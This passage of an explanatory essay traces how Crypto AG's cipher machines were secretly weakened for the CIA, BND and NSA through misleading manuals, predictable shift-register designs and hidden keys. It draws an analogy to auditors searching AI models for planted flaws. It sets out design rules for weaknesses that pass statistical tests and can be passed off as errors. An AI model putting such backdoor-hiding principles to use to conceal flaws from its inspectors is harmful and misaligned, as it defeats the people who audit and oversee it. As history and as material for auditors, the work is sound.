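# How Crypto AG's weakened cipher machines passed customers' inspection, and what that implies for inspecting AI models

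## Crypto AG, its machines and its secret owners

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish engineer, opened it in Zug in 1952, and it operated until 2018. Two intelligence services, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly owned it from June 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from 1994. Through the company, the owners sold many governments machines whose ciphers could be broken by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, and its German counterpart.

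Some of these governments employed their own codebreakers, yet they kept buying the machines for decades. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by the founders of a cipher-machine museum in Eindhoven, Italian, Egyptian, Syrian, Yugoslav and Argentine users all found weaknesses in their machines during the 1970s. Suspicion of the company was also public. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2020) remarked that the rigging was hardly news and that only the documents were new. But the users who found weaknesses had no proof that the flaws were deliberate, and no replacement they could be sure was better. An auditor looking for a flaw that someone may have planted in an AI model faces a version of the same problem.

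### What a cipher machine does

A machine of this family turns a short secret, the key, into a long random-looking sequence, the keystream. It then combines the keystream with the message one symbol at a time. On a machine that works in bits, combining means adding without carrying, so 1 and 1 give 0. If the message is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the encrypted text is 1101. The receiver sets the same key on an identical machine, which produces the same keystream, and adds it to the encrypted text to recover 1011.

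The cipher's security depends on the keystream, which cannot be truly random because the receiver has to reproduce it. Any machine with a limited number of internal states must also eventually return to an earlier state and start over. The number of steps before the keystream repeats is its period. A short period makes the cipher insecure because different pieces of text end up encrypted with the same stretch of keystream. If a codebreaker adds two such ciphertexts together, the keystream cancels out and leaves the sum of two ordinary texts, which a patient person can separate by guessing likely words.

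Codebreakers can also guess parts of a message, because diplomats write in set phrases, and sometimes they get hold of the original wording. Adding the known wording to the encrypted text exposes the keystream at that spot. The codebreaker then tries to work back from the keystream to the key, which decrypts everything else the sender encrypted with it. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack, and a sound cipher has to withstand it.

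Hagelin's mechanical machines generate their keystream with pin-wheels. Each wheel has a ring of small pins, which the operator pushes to one side or the other as part of the key. After each letter, every wheel advances by one pin. The pins at the reading point determine how many bars of a drum slide sideways, and the machine shifts the letter by that number. Because the wheels have different numbers of pins, they drift out of step. Two wheels with 17 and 19 pins return to their starting position together after 17 × 19 = 323 letters. The six wheels of the M-209, which the American army used in the Second World War, have 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 pins and take 101,405,850 letters. In the CX-52, which Hagelin developed in the early 1950s, the wheels move irregularly. Crypto Museum reports that this defeated every existing method of solving his machines.

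In the 1960s electronics began to replace the wheels with shift registers. A shift register is a row of stored bits that moves one place to the left at each step. The bit that drops out at the left end is the next bit of keystream, and the machine fills the gap at the right with the sum of bits from certain chosen positions. The choice of positions affects how soon the keystream repeats, as a four-bit example shows. If the register starts at 1000 and always refills with the sum of the first and second bits, it outputs 100010011010111 and then repeats. Its period is 15, the most a four-bit register with this sort of rule can reach. If it refills with the sum of the first and third bits instead, it outputs 100010 and repeats every six bits. The two versions look the same, take the same key and contain the same parts, and differ only in the position of one wire.

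Real machines combined several longer registers in complicated ways, so nobody could judge their strength by glancing at the wiring. The industry calls the part that does this work the cryptologic, whether it is built in metal, circuits or software.

### Why a customer could own the machine and not know

A government that bought such a machine could take it apart, check that ones and zeros came up equally often, look for repeats, and try whatever attacks its people knew. These tests could prove that a cipher was bad, but they could not prove that no other attack existed.

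A long key can also hide a weak cipher. Early press accounts said the machines gave away their keys through a back door. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, reject this for Crypto AG's products in general and say that the machines simply produced weaker ciphers than the purchasers expected, sometimes with shorter keys. A cipher's strength depends on its effective key length, the number of key bits that an informed attacker still has to search. Suppose the customer counts 100 key bits, about 10³⁰ possibilities, but the machine's designer knows a shortcut that leaves only 40 bits to try. The designer then has about a trillion possibilities to search, which a large computer can do.

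Dover and Aldrich, historians of intelligence, give unequal resources as the main explanation. The NSA knew how the messages would be encrypted and owned machines like the first Cray supercomputer, which cost $10 million, while many customers in poorer countries had little research capacity. This must be a large part of the answer, but it explains less about Italy or Yugoslavia, whose cryptanalysts were good enough to find something.

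Well before the war ended, William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's, understood that Hagelin's machines were safe in theory but that an operator could set them up in ways that made them easy to break. Buyers therefore needed instructions, which the seller wrote. The National Security Archive (2020), an American institute that collects declassified records, finds support in Friedman's papers for the theory that different classes of customer received different instructions for the CX-52. A 1957 memorandum mentions secret marks printed on the booklets to tell the classes apart. An inspector who examined the machine but trusted the booklet would have missed the problem.

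Buyers may also have trusted the machines because other buyers did. Andreas Linde, the Swedish entrepreneur who took over the international business in 2018, told the Washington Post that he had heard the old allegations but thought they were "just rumors" (the Daily Herald carries the Post's investigation as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*). Because the company still had large government contracts, he assumed that those governments had tested the products vigorously and would have left if they had found anything.

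### From a private understanding to ownership

Hagelin owed his fortune to the M-209, about 140,000 of which were built by an American typewriter factory. When he returned to Europe and began work on the CX-52, Friedman saw that the United States might soon be unable to read most of the world's encrypted traffic. In January 1950, Friedman suggested a bargain. Hagelin would sell only "readable" machines, the agencies' word for machines whose ciphers they could break. The CIA would control sales of the new CX models, and Hagelin would get $700,000 for the business he lost.

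The sources disagree about when this became an agreement. According to the Post, the two men shook hands on it over dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1951. According to Crypto Museum, Friedman's superiors rejected his draft twice, the second time in June 1951, because they did not trust Hagelin, who meanwhile behaved as if they had accepted. The National Security Archive dates the first agreement to 1955, when Friedman travelled to Zug with an official proposal. These accounts are all compatible with an unwritten deal. Hagelin did not keep to it very strictly. In 1957, with unsold CX machines piling up, he quietly sold 347 of them to countries on the forbidden list.

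On 10 November 1960 the CIA formalized the arrangement in a licensing agreement. Hagelin kept the company and agreed not to sell secure machines to a list of countries. Crypto Museum puts his compensation at $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, and the Post at $855,000 plus $70,000 a year, although both worked from the same CIA history.

So far this was what intelligence officers call a denial operation, which keeps good equipment away from certain governments. The Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020) describes a sales policy under which secure machines went to NATO countries and Switzerland and less secure ones to everyone else. Those other customers received older or simpler models with the ordinary weaknesses of their type. In principle, a customer could discover this by obtaining a better machine and comparing it with their own.

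Supplying machines with a planted weakness, a deliberate flaw disguised as sound work, was a further step, and it is unclear who first wanted to take it. According to the Post, American officials had long considered asking Hagelin to let them tamper with his products, but Friedman stopped them because he thought Hagelin would feel this went too far. According to Crypto Museum, Hagelin himself suggested in 1953 that the NSA might design the cryptologic of the CX-52.

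By the mid-1960s, Crypto AG had to switch to electronic machines or lose its market to firms that the Americans did not control, but it had almost nobody who could design circuits. The NSA offered to supply the cryptologic. One of its analysts, Peter Jenks, had worked out how to build a shift register whose output looked random to an outsider but was open to attack by someone who knew the design. The company's first electronic machine, the H-460, used an NSA cryptologic.

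Intelligence officers call this sort of operation "active measures". Comparing an old model with a new one no longer helped the customer, because the newest product was now the rigged one. The agencies no longer had to hope that a target would make do with old stock. They could supply machines whose messages they could read to any government that wanted modern equipment. Governments did want it, and the company's sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, according to a table in the CIA history quoted by the Post.

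By then the agencies owned the firm. French intelligence had approached Hagelin in 1967 with a plan to buy it together with the Germans. In 1969 the CIA agreed to join on condition that the French were excluded. Hagelin, aged 77, sold his shares to the BND on 4 June 1970, and the BND passed half of them to the CIA under a memorandum of 12 June. The price was 25 million Swiss francs, which the Post gives as $5.75 million. Crypto Museum gives about $7 million, but the Post's figure better fits the exchange rate of the time, roughly 4.3 francs to the dollar. The two agencies had agreed beforehand to split a sum of $7 million.

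The agencies hid the purchase behind a Liechtenstein law firm, a German trustee company and bearer shares, which carry no name and belong to whoever holds the paper. Hardly anyone at the company was "witting", the agencies' term for someone who knew of their role. Sture Nyberg was the only witting member of the new board of directors. Customers and employees who wanted to know who owned the company could not find out from the lawyers, who did not discuss their clients.

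The BND sold its half to the CIA in June 1994 for about $17 million. In 2018 the company's managers bought the Swiss part of the business, and Linde bought the international part. On 11 February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF made the ownership public.

### How many countries

Published counts of the customers differ by a factor of two. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, in *Operation Rubicon*, give a figure of over sixty countries. The Post gives more than 120, as do Brustolin (2020) and Dover and Aldrich, who cite no source for the number. The two figures may count different things. Crypto Museum used the leaked documents to list the countries whose messages the agencies wanted to read. It found 62, plus the United Nations, and warns that the real list is probably longer. The larger figure may include everyone who bought from the company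 into the present century, including governments that received secure machines.

The original promise covered all of NATO, but the NSA kept removing allies, including Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey, from the favoured group despite German objections. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG. Even so, at times in the 1980s its machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded, according to the documents the Post's reporters read.

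### What the account rests on

Most public knowledge of the years after 1960 comes from two sets of internal papers. In 2004 the CIA finished a 96-page history called *Minerva*, after its code name for the company. Dover and Aldrich say that it condenses a secret three-volume study, and that the CIA gave it an artificially low classification so that the BND could have a copy. German veterans thought it inaccurate and wrote their own recollections in response. The Post dates these to 2008, and Dover and Aldrich date them to 2011 and 2012. Both may be right for different pieces, since the German papers that Crypto Museum cites run from September 2008 to November 2012.

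The writers on both sides were proud of the operation. Dover and Aldrich argue that because the Germans were writing against the Americans, the two sides' agreement on the essentials is compelling. This seems right for the ownership and the dates. The argument is weaker for things both services would have liked to believe, such as how well their experts had hidden the weaknesses or how readily customers accepted an excuse. The accounts also contain plain mistakes. The CIA's historian writes that Jenks died of cancer in 1979, but Crypto Museum found that he left the NSA that year and lived for another ten years.

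Few outsiders have read these papers. The journalists' source allowed them to publish only excerpts. Crypto Museum's founders advised the journalists on technical questions, and Dover and Aldrich were academic advisers to the broadcasters. So accounts that appear to confirm one another are largely readings of the same documents by people who worked together. The CIA history has still not been published in full. On a page last changed in September 2025, Crypto Museum describes its copy as an unreleased draft and says it will not publish the draft because it contains real names. Greenewald (2020) posted the CIA's reply to a request for its Crypto AG records, in which the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

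This secrecy has fed doubts about whether the history is genuine, but the evidence that it is genuine is stronger. Intel Today's blog post *CRYPTO AG* (2020) objects to the history's odd title and its confusion of "ensure" with "insure", which are weak grounds for doubt. American and German officials did not dispute the documents when the Post asked, and Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA in the late 1970s, confirmed the material. In November 2020 a Swiss parliamentary committee reported on the affair using files the Swiss state had kept.

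The evidence for the 1950s is better because Friedman's letters and reports date from the time. In 2014 the NSA released more than 7,600 documents from his career, though most remain heavily redacted, according to Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG*. The National Security Archive could not establish from them exactly how the CX-52 was limited for some customers. Friedman retired in 1958, and others took over the correspondence with the company.

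Two other sources do not depend on the leak. The first is former employees, who had told reporters about weak algorithms and visits from the NSA by 1995, long before the CIA history surfaced, though they were recalling events from twenty years earlier. The second is the machines themselves, many of which survive. Anyone who has one can test how strong its cipher is, but a historian still needs the papers and the witnesses to learn why a design was weak.

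## How the machines were weakened, according to CIA and BND records

As the machines changed, the agencies went from writing misleading instruction booklets to altering the way the wheels moved, and from the mid-1960s they supplied whole algorithms. The Washington Post's original article, *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), and Crypto Museum both drew on the two services' internal histories, but neither sets out a complete algorithm. Readers can usually learn what kind of weakness a machine had and who designed it, but they have to rely on the agencies' own account of how well it worked.

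### Misleading instructions for a strong machine

The strength of the CX-52 depends on how the operator sets it. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on historical cipher machines, describes a version with six wheels of 47 pins each. Hagelin built many variants, and Crypto Museum describes CX-52 wheels of different sizes. If all six 47-pin wheels moved one pin at every letter, they would return to their starting position after 47 letters. The machine avoids this by moving its wheels irregularly, so that some stand still while others advance.

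A simplified machine with two 47-pin wheels shows how much the period then depends on the operator. Suppose the first wheel moves at every letter, and the second moves only when an active pin on the first is at the reading point. If the operator has made 20 pins active, each full turn of the first wheel moves the second forward 20 places. Because 47 is a prime number, the two wheels return to their starting position together only after 47 full turns of the first, or 2,209 letters. If the operator has made all the pins active, or none of them, the pair repeats after 47 letters. Six wheels have about 10.8 billion possible positions, which is the upper limit for the period, but a bad setting can make the period far shorter.

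The real machine follows more complicated rules, but it has the same problem. According to Crypto Museum, users could easily choose a weak key without knowing it, so the American army and NATO never adopted the CX-52.

The agencies then made deliberate use of this accident. Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system* describes manuals whose guidelines for "proper" use led the operator to a setting with a short period. This required no change to the machine, and a customer who ignored the manual and chose the pins well would have been safe.

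It is uncertain when the manuals began to differ between customers. Crypto Museum reports that the NSA and the CIA agreed in 1963 to rewrite the manuals so that different customers would understand secure operation differently. It adds that the NSA had promised to write such manuals under the earlier understanding with Hagelin but had never done so. This is hard to reconcile with the 1957 memorandum in Friedman's papers about secretly marked booklets. Perhaps the company produced its own graded booklets in the 1950s and the NSA took over later, or the 1957 scheme was never carried out.

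At least one surviving machine also has a weakness built into its hardware. In *CX-52/C-52 by Crypto AG*, a collector describes his C-52, a sister model whose drum has five bars for moving the wheels. Three of the bars are disabled. The other two move the first two wheels by one place and the last four by two places at every letter, and the user cannot change this without replacing the bars. The collector concludes that the wheel movement added nothing to the cipher's strength, and he links this to Hagelin's agreement with the Americans. He is probably right about the strength, because a codebreaker who knows the rule can calculate how far each wheel has moved after any number of letters. The link to the agreement is a guess based on one machine, which might be a cheaper variant.

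### The CX-52M: a long period that the NSA could predict

The booklets worked only if customers followed them. NSA mathematician Peter Jenks, whom Crypto Museum's *Peter Jenks* calls the architect of the company's backdoors, found a way to weaken the machines without the customer's cooperation. He tried his idea on the mechanical CX-52 before applying it to electronic machines.

Jenks changed the wheel movement so that the machine ran through a long period whatever key the operator set. The movement looked irregular, but he could predict it. Crypto AG sold the modified machine, the CX-52M, as a more secure version of the CX-52, and customers ordered it in large numbers. Hagelin knew what the modification did and kept quiet. Crypto Museum dates the change to 1965 in its history of the operation and to the early 1960s in its survey of weaknesses.

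The sales claim was partly true, because the new model did remove the old one's fault. A careful customer who knew about short periods would have tested the CX-52M for them and found none. But a long period does not make a keystream unpredictable. A four-bit shift register with the best possible wiring repeats only after 15 steps, yet anyone who knows the wiring can work out the rest of the keystream from four consecutive bits, because those bits are the contents of the register. A 40-bit register of the same kind has a period of about a trillion steps, but 40 consecutive bits, or eight letters in the five-bit code that teleprinters used, are enough to predict it.

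The CX-52M used wheels rather than a register, and the details of Jenks's change remain unpublished. The change presumably helped codebreakers in a similar way. Irregular wheel movement had defeated the existing attacks on Hagelin's machines, and a codebreaker who could predict that movement mainly had the pins left to work out.

### The H-460 and the T-450

Crypto AG's first electronic machine, the H-460, implemented the same idea in circuits. It was a desktop machine with a keyboard and a printer. The T-450 was a version for teleprinter lines that used the same NSA cryptographic logic.

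The sources give different dates for the H-460. Crypto Museum writes in its history of the operation that the NSA delivered a first readable version in March 1965, but its *H-460* gives 1966 as the year of the design. The NSA may have revised what it first sent. Miller dates the machine's release to 1967, whereas Crypto Museum dates the first deliveries to 1970.

An operator set a basic key of 25 letters behind a lock on the side of the machine, and added a five-letter key for each message. Twenty-five letters allow about 2 × 10³⁵ settings (117 bits), far more than anyone could search, then or now. Without a detailed description of the machine's cryptologic, outsiders cannot calculate the effective key length against someone who knew the design. Crypto Museum, which owns an H-4605, one of the later versions, was still asking readers for such a description of any version in November 2025.

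The accounts also describe slightly different weaknesses. Miller quotes Jenks's idea that a circuit "carefully designed by a clever crypto-mathematician" could seem to produce an endless random stream while repeating at intervals short enough for the NSA's computers to exploit. Crypto Museum writes that the sequence was more or less predictable, which could be true even of a machine that hardly ever repeats, like the CX-52M. The H-460 may have had both weaknesses, or one writer may have simplified.

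If the weakness was in the period, a customer could still have missed it. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine's keystream repeats after a billion letters. A customer who ran the machine day and night at ten letters a second would wait about three years for the first repeat. An agency intercepting messages across a whole diplomatic network could exploit the repetition without waiting that long, by comparing messages with each other. If it collects 1,000 messages of 1,000 letters each, and they start at random points in the same cycle, it can expect about one pair to share a stretch of keystream. With 10,000 messages, it can expect about a hundred pairs.

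The first H-460 had five circuit boards, each doing the work of one cipher wheel. The Italian army ordered 280 machines, received 82 in 1970 and returned them all because temperature changes and vibration disrupted the electronics. The German cipher authority, the Zentralstelle für das Chiffrierwesen (ZfCh), which did the BND's codebreaking, then reviewed the design and had Siemens help rebuild it. The 1972 version used three boards and had no moving parts in the cryptologic, but it kept the NSA's shift registers.

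In November 1972 the ZfCh asked the NSA how to break the H-460 and the T-450, and the NSA refused to say. Frank Raven, the official responsible, did not want to discuss anything older than the joint purchase of the company. In the spring of 1973 he allowed informal talks on condition that nobody wrote anything down, which may be partly why so little about the attack is on record. The ZfCh was as well placed as any inspector could be, since it employed professional codebreakers, had reviewed the machine and knew it had a weakness. It may have asked only to save itself the work, but its request suggests that access to the design did not make the weakness obvious, even to people who were looking for it.

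After customers complained in 1976, Dave Frasier of the NSA designed stronger cryptographic logic, which the company fitted from 1977. The NSA could still read messages encrypted with it, but with much more effort. Each country got its own variant, identified by the last digit of the model number. According to Crypto Museum, this prevented a customer from reading its neighbours' messages. It must also have made it harder for two customers to compare findings, since their machines were supposed to differ. Examining the boards would not have helped them, because workers had wired each one by hand, leaving a tangle of insulated copper wire that the museum compares to a spider's web.

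The ZfCh, like the NSA, supplied a weak algorithm. Around 1967 it helped Crypto AG develop the MCC-314, which encrypted many channels at once, and provided an algorithm that let the ZfCh read the encrypted messages. This was three years before the Germans owned any part of the firm.

### The HC-500 series: the algorithm becomes software

Crypto AG's engineers had been working on a replacement for the H-460 since 1970 but still had no machine by 1973, so the owners took over the project. The NSA thought it could design the new model in six months, but this was far too optimistic, and in mid-1974 the partners brought in Motorola. Its Government Electronics Division in Phoenix took the NSA's algorithm, another design by Jenks, and wrote it as a program for the Motorola 6800, an early microprocessor. The engineers believed nobody had built a cipher machine this way before. Motorola delivered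 prototypes in September 1975, and the first 30 machines went on the market in early 1977.

This desktop model, the HC-570, was complicated and expensive and sold badly. Related models sold much better. Siemens in Munich developed the portable HC-520, which became popular in South America. The HC-550 had the same cryptologic in a flat black box under a Siemens teleprinter, and the HC-530 was a briefcase version for use over the telephone.

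Moving the cipher into software changed what an inspector had to examine. The H-460's cipher was in its wiring, which a patient technician could in principle trace. The HC-520's cipher was in memory chips on a standard processor board, so two machines with identical circuits could run different ciphers. An inspector had to extract the program from the chips and understand it, at a time when few governments had people who could do that.

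It also made repairs easier. The NSA meant Jenks's algorithm to last at least 20 years, but in February 1979, less than two years after the launch, an engineer in Zug found that 100 characters of known plaintext were enough to break it. By then the company had sold more than 1,700 machines. Frasier wrote a replacement that stopped this attack. For the HC-520, it came as three new memory chips, which a skilled technician had to solder onto the board. Crypto Museum reports that the revised algorithm was considerably harder for the NSA and the ZfCh to break. The agencies had to give up some of their advantage to keep the rest, as they had with the H-460.

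### The CSE-280 and the story of the transmitted key

In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen wrote that Crypto AG's machines sent their secret key along with the encrypted message, so the NSA only had to pick it out. Crypto Museum rejects this as a general account, as do Dover and Aldrich. The museum knows of one Crypto AG machine that worked this way, the CSE-280.

The CSE-280 encrypted speech for radio. Older voice scramblers only rearranged the sound, but the CSE-280 converted it to bits and encrypted them. The receiving machine had to start its keystream at the same point as the sender's, so each transmission began with a preamble, a short burst of data that synchronized the two machines. The ZfCh, which had developed the CSE-280 with the company in the early 1970s, hid the key in the preamble. According to Crypto Museum, someone who knew where to look could reconstruct the entire key.

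Miller writes that the NSA did not install crude back doors or program the machines to reveal their keys. This does not contradict the account of the CSE-280, because that machine was a German design.

A hidden key is more convenient for the eavesdropper than a weakened algorithm because it lets them read the traffic without a supercomputer. It is also riskier, because anyone else who discovers the trick can do the same. The key is hidden in the preamble sent every time somebody speaks, so a customer could record many preambles under one key and many under another, and look for bits that changed with the key. Syria noticed the badly hidden key in 1976. The company's head of research, who had already worked out how it was done, repaired the machine without permission, which made the Syrian army's traffic unreadable to eavesdroppers.

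### Widman's algorithm of 1981

After so many discoveries, the partners wanted weaknesses that a good engineer could not find. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom Swedish intelligence had suggested, and the company gave him the title of scientific adviser. He quickly saw that Frasier's repair of the HC-500 was only a stopgap and began work on a replacement, which the company released in 1981 and put into every new HC-500.

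The new algorithm had to resist a known-plaintext attack by somebody who understood the whole design, yet its makers still had to be able to read the messages it encrypted. Crypto Museum states that it withstood an advanced attack of this kind and was just as exploitable as before. If so, the agencies must have known a shortcut that is not obvious from the design. That shortcut has not been made public. One is mathematically possible, but the claim that this one was so well hidden comes from people who were pleased with the algorithm. Widman himself was less sure at times. When Chile complained about its ciphers, he feared that Chilean cryptanalysts were very close to breaking their own HC-500 machines, though it is unclear which version of the algorithm they had.

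The partners also wrote down their requirements for a rigged algorithm. The Post's text in the Daily Herald quotes two of them from the BND history. The weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

The first rule is easier to satisfy than the second. Statistical tests check whether a keystream has too many ones, too many repeats or some other visible pattern. The output of a long shift register passes many of these tests but is still easy to predict, so a cipher can satisfy the rule and still be very weak.

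The second rule is more unusual because it assumes that the customer will find the flaw. It limits designers to weaknesses that a programmer or mathematician might have introduced by mistake. An inspector who finds such a flaw has proved that the machine is insecure, but not that anyone meant it to be. The company can then apologize and send new chips. It had been making such excuses since the H-460, but the new rules required its designers to plan them in advance.

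By the late 1980s the NSA expected this work to get harder. Many countries had learned how to judge an algorithm by following the public debate about cryptography, and a design now also had to withstand scrutiny by university mathematicians.

### Secure for some, readable for others

Miller writes that Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. The Germans called this the two-cryptologics approach. The 1960 licensing agreement placed Sweden, Switzerland and NATO in the favoured group, and an attached chart governed sales to everyone else.

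In the mechanical period, supplying a weak machine sometimes meant persuading a customer to give up a secure one. Brazil had bought the CX-52/RT, which replaces the wheels with a reader for a punched tape of random characters and is unbreakable if the operator never uses a tape twice. When Hagelin learned in 1960 how much the Americans cared about Latin America, he persuaded the Brazilians to exchange it for the CX-52-M-27, which the NSA could read. Electronic machines made such substitutions simpler because the company could put a different encryption algorithm in the same case.

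The partners argued constantly about which allies should get the secure version, and by the late 1980s the NSA's targets even included Portugal and Belgium. Widman refused to produce readable equipment for certain customers. A BND officer recalled that after the Germans sold their share in 1994, the Americans changed some of the algorithms and the Germans could no longer break them. According to the CIA's account, the agency continued to share the results.

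Because there were two versions, a customer could learn almost nothing from other customers' experience. A government could test its own machine thoroughly, correctly find it sound, and still mislead the next buyer by recommending it. When Andreas Linde reasoned in 2018 that so many governments could not all have missed a problem, he assumed they had all tested the same version.

NSA representatives who visited Zug in August 1970 were dismayed to find that Crypto AG's engineers modified machines for almost any customer who asked. They worried about losing control of the algorithms, but the practice also gave the company an innocent explanation for selling different ciphers under one model name.

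### How the algorithms reached the factory

Nearly all of Crypto AG's engineers were unaware of the operation, so the agencies could not send them an NSA design directly. The Germans worked through Siemens instead. The ZfCh told Siemens what it wanted, and Siemens passed this on through its advisory board, the Beirat, which officially helped Crypto AG with new products. According to the Daily Herald, Siemens received five per cent of Crypto AG's sales for its advice. This also protected the owners, because Siemens could pretend to own Crypto AG if anyone asked too many questions.

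The Americans used a cover firm called Intercom Associates, whose consultants were really NSA and CIA staff. They advised Crypto AG's engineers in Zug directly or sent the NSA's algorithms to Motorola, which built them into products for Crypto AG. Motorola's chief executive, Bob Galvin, knew he was working for American intelligence, but according to Crypto Museum, the CIA let him believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

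The minutes of an August 1975 meeting are evidence for this route from outside the leaked histories. People from Crypto AG and Intercom Associates met at Motorola, and the minutes also list Nora Mackebee of the NSA and Herb Frank of the CIA. The Baltimore Sun obtained the minutes in 1995, when Crypto AG's chief executive called the allegation nonsense. They show that the NSA took part in designing the machines, but not that it weakened them. Evidence of that still has to come from the histories, the engineers or an analysis of the ciphers.

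Once Widman had settled in, he left Zug every six weeks for a secret meeting with people from the NSA and the ZfCh, where they agreed on changes and worked out new algorithms. He then gave the designs to the company's engineers, who now received them from a respected colleague instead of a consultant they hardly knew.

### How much the agencies could read

Crypto Museum gives several figures for what the NSA achieved by about 1980.

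| Source of the intercepted traffic | Share the NSA read |
|---|---|
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines (C-36, M-209, C-446, C-52) | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced | 96% |
| New machines from Gretag, an independent Swiss competitor | 7% |

The documents use the jump from 7 to 96 per cent, the figure most favourable to the operation, to measure what the NSA would have lost without Crypto AG. That assumes the customers would otherwise have bought machines as good as Gretag's. Some surely would have, but Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen other manufacturers that Western services controlled to some degree, so a customer who left Crypto AG could easily have ended up with another machine whose messages those services could read.

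The NSA read 82 per cent of the traffic from the old mechanical machines, mostly because of weaknesses that Hagelin had never intended. The planted weaknesses therefore preserved this access when customers moved to electronic machines. The NSA read 50 per cent of CX-52 traffic, which fits what one would expect of a machine that was weak only when its settings were, although the figure does not separate customers who had misleading booklets from the rest.

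A broader estimate covers 1977, when the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the encrypted messages it intercepted. According to the documents, it would have read 29 per cent or less without the company. This implies that the operation supplied about 49 per cent or more of what the NSA could read, which is close to the roughly 40 per cent that the same documents give for certain times in the 1980s. The 57 and 29 per cent figures exclude messages that the NSA never intercepted, for instance because they went by cable.

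The best-known figure concerns Iran, and its two published versions differ. According to Crypto Museum, the agencies decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, 80 to 90 per cent of the country's total traffic. According to the Daily Herald, American services intercepted more than 19,000 messages during the whole Iran-Iraq war and could read 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's communications. The first version amounts to about 52 messages a day and the second to six or seven. Both writers worked from the CIA history, so one of them has probably misread it, and only publishing the history would settle which.

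All these figures are for the Americans. Miller writes that the planted weaknesses at times cut a task of months to seconds. The ZfCh had no Cray supercomputer until 1985, but one of its officers claimed that it was just as successful as the Americans, thanks to a programming technique the Germans called *Hypothesenverfolgung*, or hypothesis tracking. The CIA never found out whether this was true, because the partners shared their intercepts but not their results. If the officer was right, a small team of good codebreakers who knew the design could sometimes exploit the weaknesses without enormous computers.

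## What published analysis of similar ciphers shows about hiding a weakness

Hardly any of Crypto AG's rigged algorithms are fully public, so outsiders cannot examine how their designers hid the flaws. However, researchers have analyzed four other ciphers from the 1980s and 1990s that somebody weakened, or seems to have weakened. Two were used in devices sold by the Dutch company Philips, a third in mobile phones, and a fourth in police radios. Crypto AG designed none of them, so they are only comparisons. But at least three of the four use shift registers, as Crypto AG's electronic machines did, and other people can repeat the analysis, which nobody can do with the CIA's account of the H-460 or the CX-52M.

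### A keystream that looks random and is easy to predict

The better of the two four-bit shift registers described earlier, which refills with the sum of its first and second bits, gives this output before it repeats:

100010011010111

An inspector who sees only the output finds eight ones and seven zeros, the most even split possible for 15 bits. If the inspector joins the end to the beginning and counts overlapping groups, 01, 10 and 11 each appear four times, 00 appears three times, and every four-bit group except 0000 appears once. Counting ones, pairs or longer groups therefore reveals nothing wrong. Longer registers with well-chosen wiring produce equally balanced output.

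Now suppose the inspector guesses that a four-bit register produced the output, but does not know which positions feed the refill. Let a, b, c and d stand for the four possible wires, with 1 for a wire that is connected and 0 for one that is not. The first eight bits, 10001001, are enough to find all four:

- The fifth bit is 1 and the four before it are 1000, so a = 1.
- The sixth bit is 0 and the four before it are 0001, so d = 0.
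- The seventh bit is 0 and the four before it are 0010, so c = 0.
- The eighth bit is 1 and the four before it are 0100, so b = 1.

The register adds its first and second bits, and the inspector can now calculate the ninth bit and every bit after it. The equations are usually more complicated than these, but a computer solves them in the same way. In general, an inspector can work out the wiring of a register with n positions from 2n bits. For a 40-bit register that is 80 bits, only twice what a codebreaker who already knew the wiring would need. An inspector who does not know the length can use the standard Berlekamp-Massey algorithm to find the shortest register that would produce the bits.

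A keystream can pass statistical tests and still be completely predictable. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) make the same point about random number generators in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, a survey of known and suspected sabotage. A bad generator is easy to write, usually isn't obviously bad, and may pass the usual tests.

Serious designers combined several registers through nonlinear functions, which multiply bits together as well as adding them. This makes the codebreaker's equations much harder to solve. A 40-bit register with no multiplication gives 40 unknowns. Allowing products of two bits can add 780 more terms, and allowing products of six bits can add millions. A good nonlinear function therefore defeats the simple attack, but it also lets a dishonest designer hide a shortcut, because the flaw can lie in how the parts are combined while each part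 looks sound.

The choice of key alone can make a cipher weak. If a four-bit register refills with the sum of its first, third and fourth bits, the key 1000 produces 1000110 before the output repeats, but the key 1111 produces only ones. A supplier who issues the keys, or writes the rules for choosing them, can therefore decide which customers get a working cipher without changing the machine. If an inspector tested the machine with different keys, the results would be correct for those keys but would not show how secure the customer's messages were. The misleading CX-52 booklets worked on this principle.

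### The PX-1000: a longer key and a weaker cipher

In 1983 a small Dutch company, Text Lite, released the PX-1000, a pocket terminal for typing messages and sending them by telephone. The company hoped to sell the device to journalists and travelling businesspeople. It encrypted messages with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that banks used. When DES was being designed, according to Schneier and colleagues, IBM originally planned 64-bit keys, the NSA wanted 48-bit keys, and they compromised on 56 bits. Anyone could see that the keys had been shortened, and 56 bits was still enough to keep out most attackers.

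Crypto Museum writes that the NSA might have been able to break DES at the time, but only with a great deal of computing power, so a cheap consumer product that used it was a serious problem. The agency turned to Philips, which bought the entire stock and shipped it to the United States. Philips then sold the terminal under its own name with a new cipher from the NSA that had a 64-bit key. A buyer who compared the two specifications would have concluded that the new version was at least as strong as the old one, and probably stronger.

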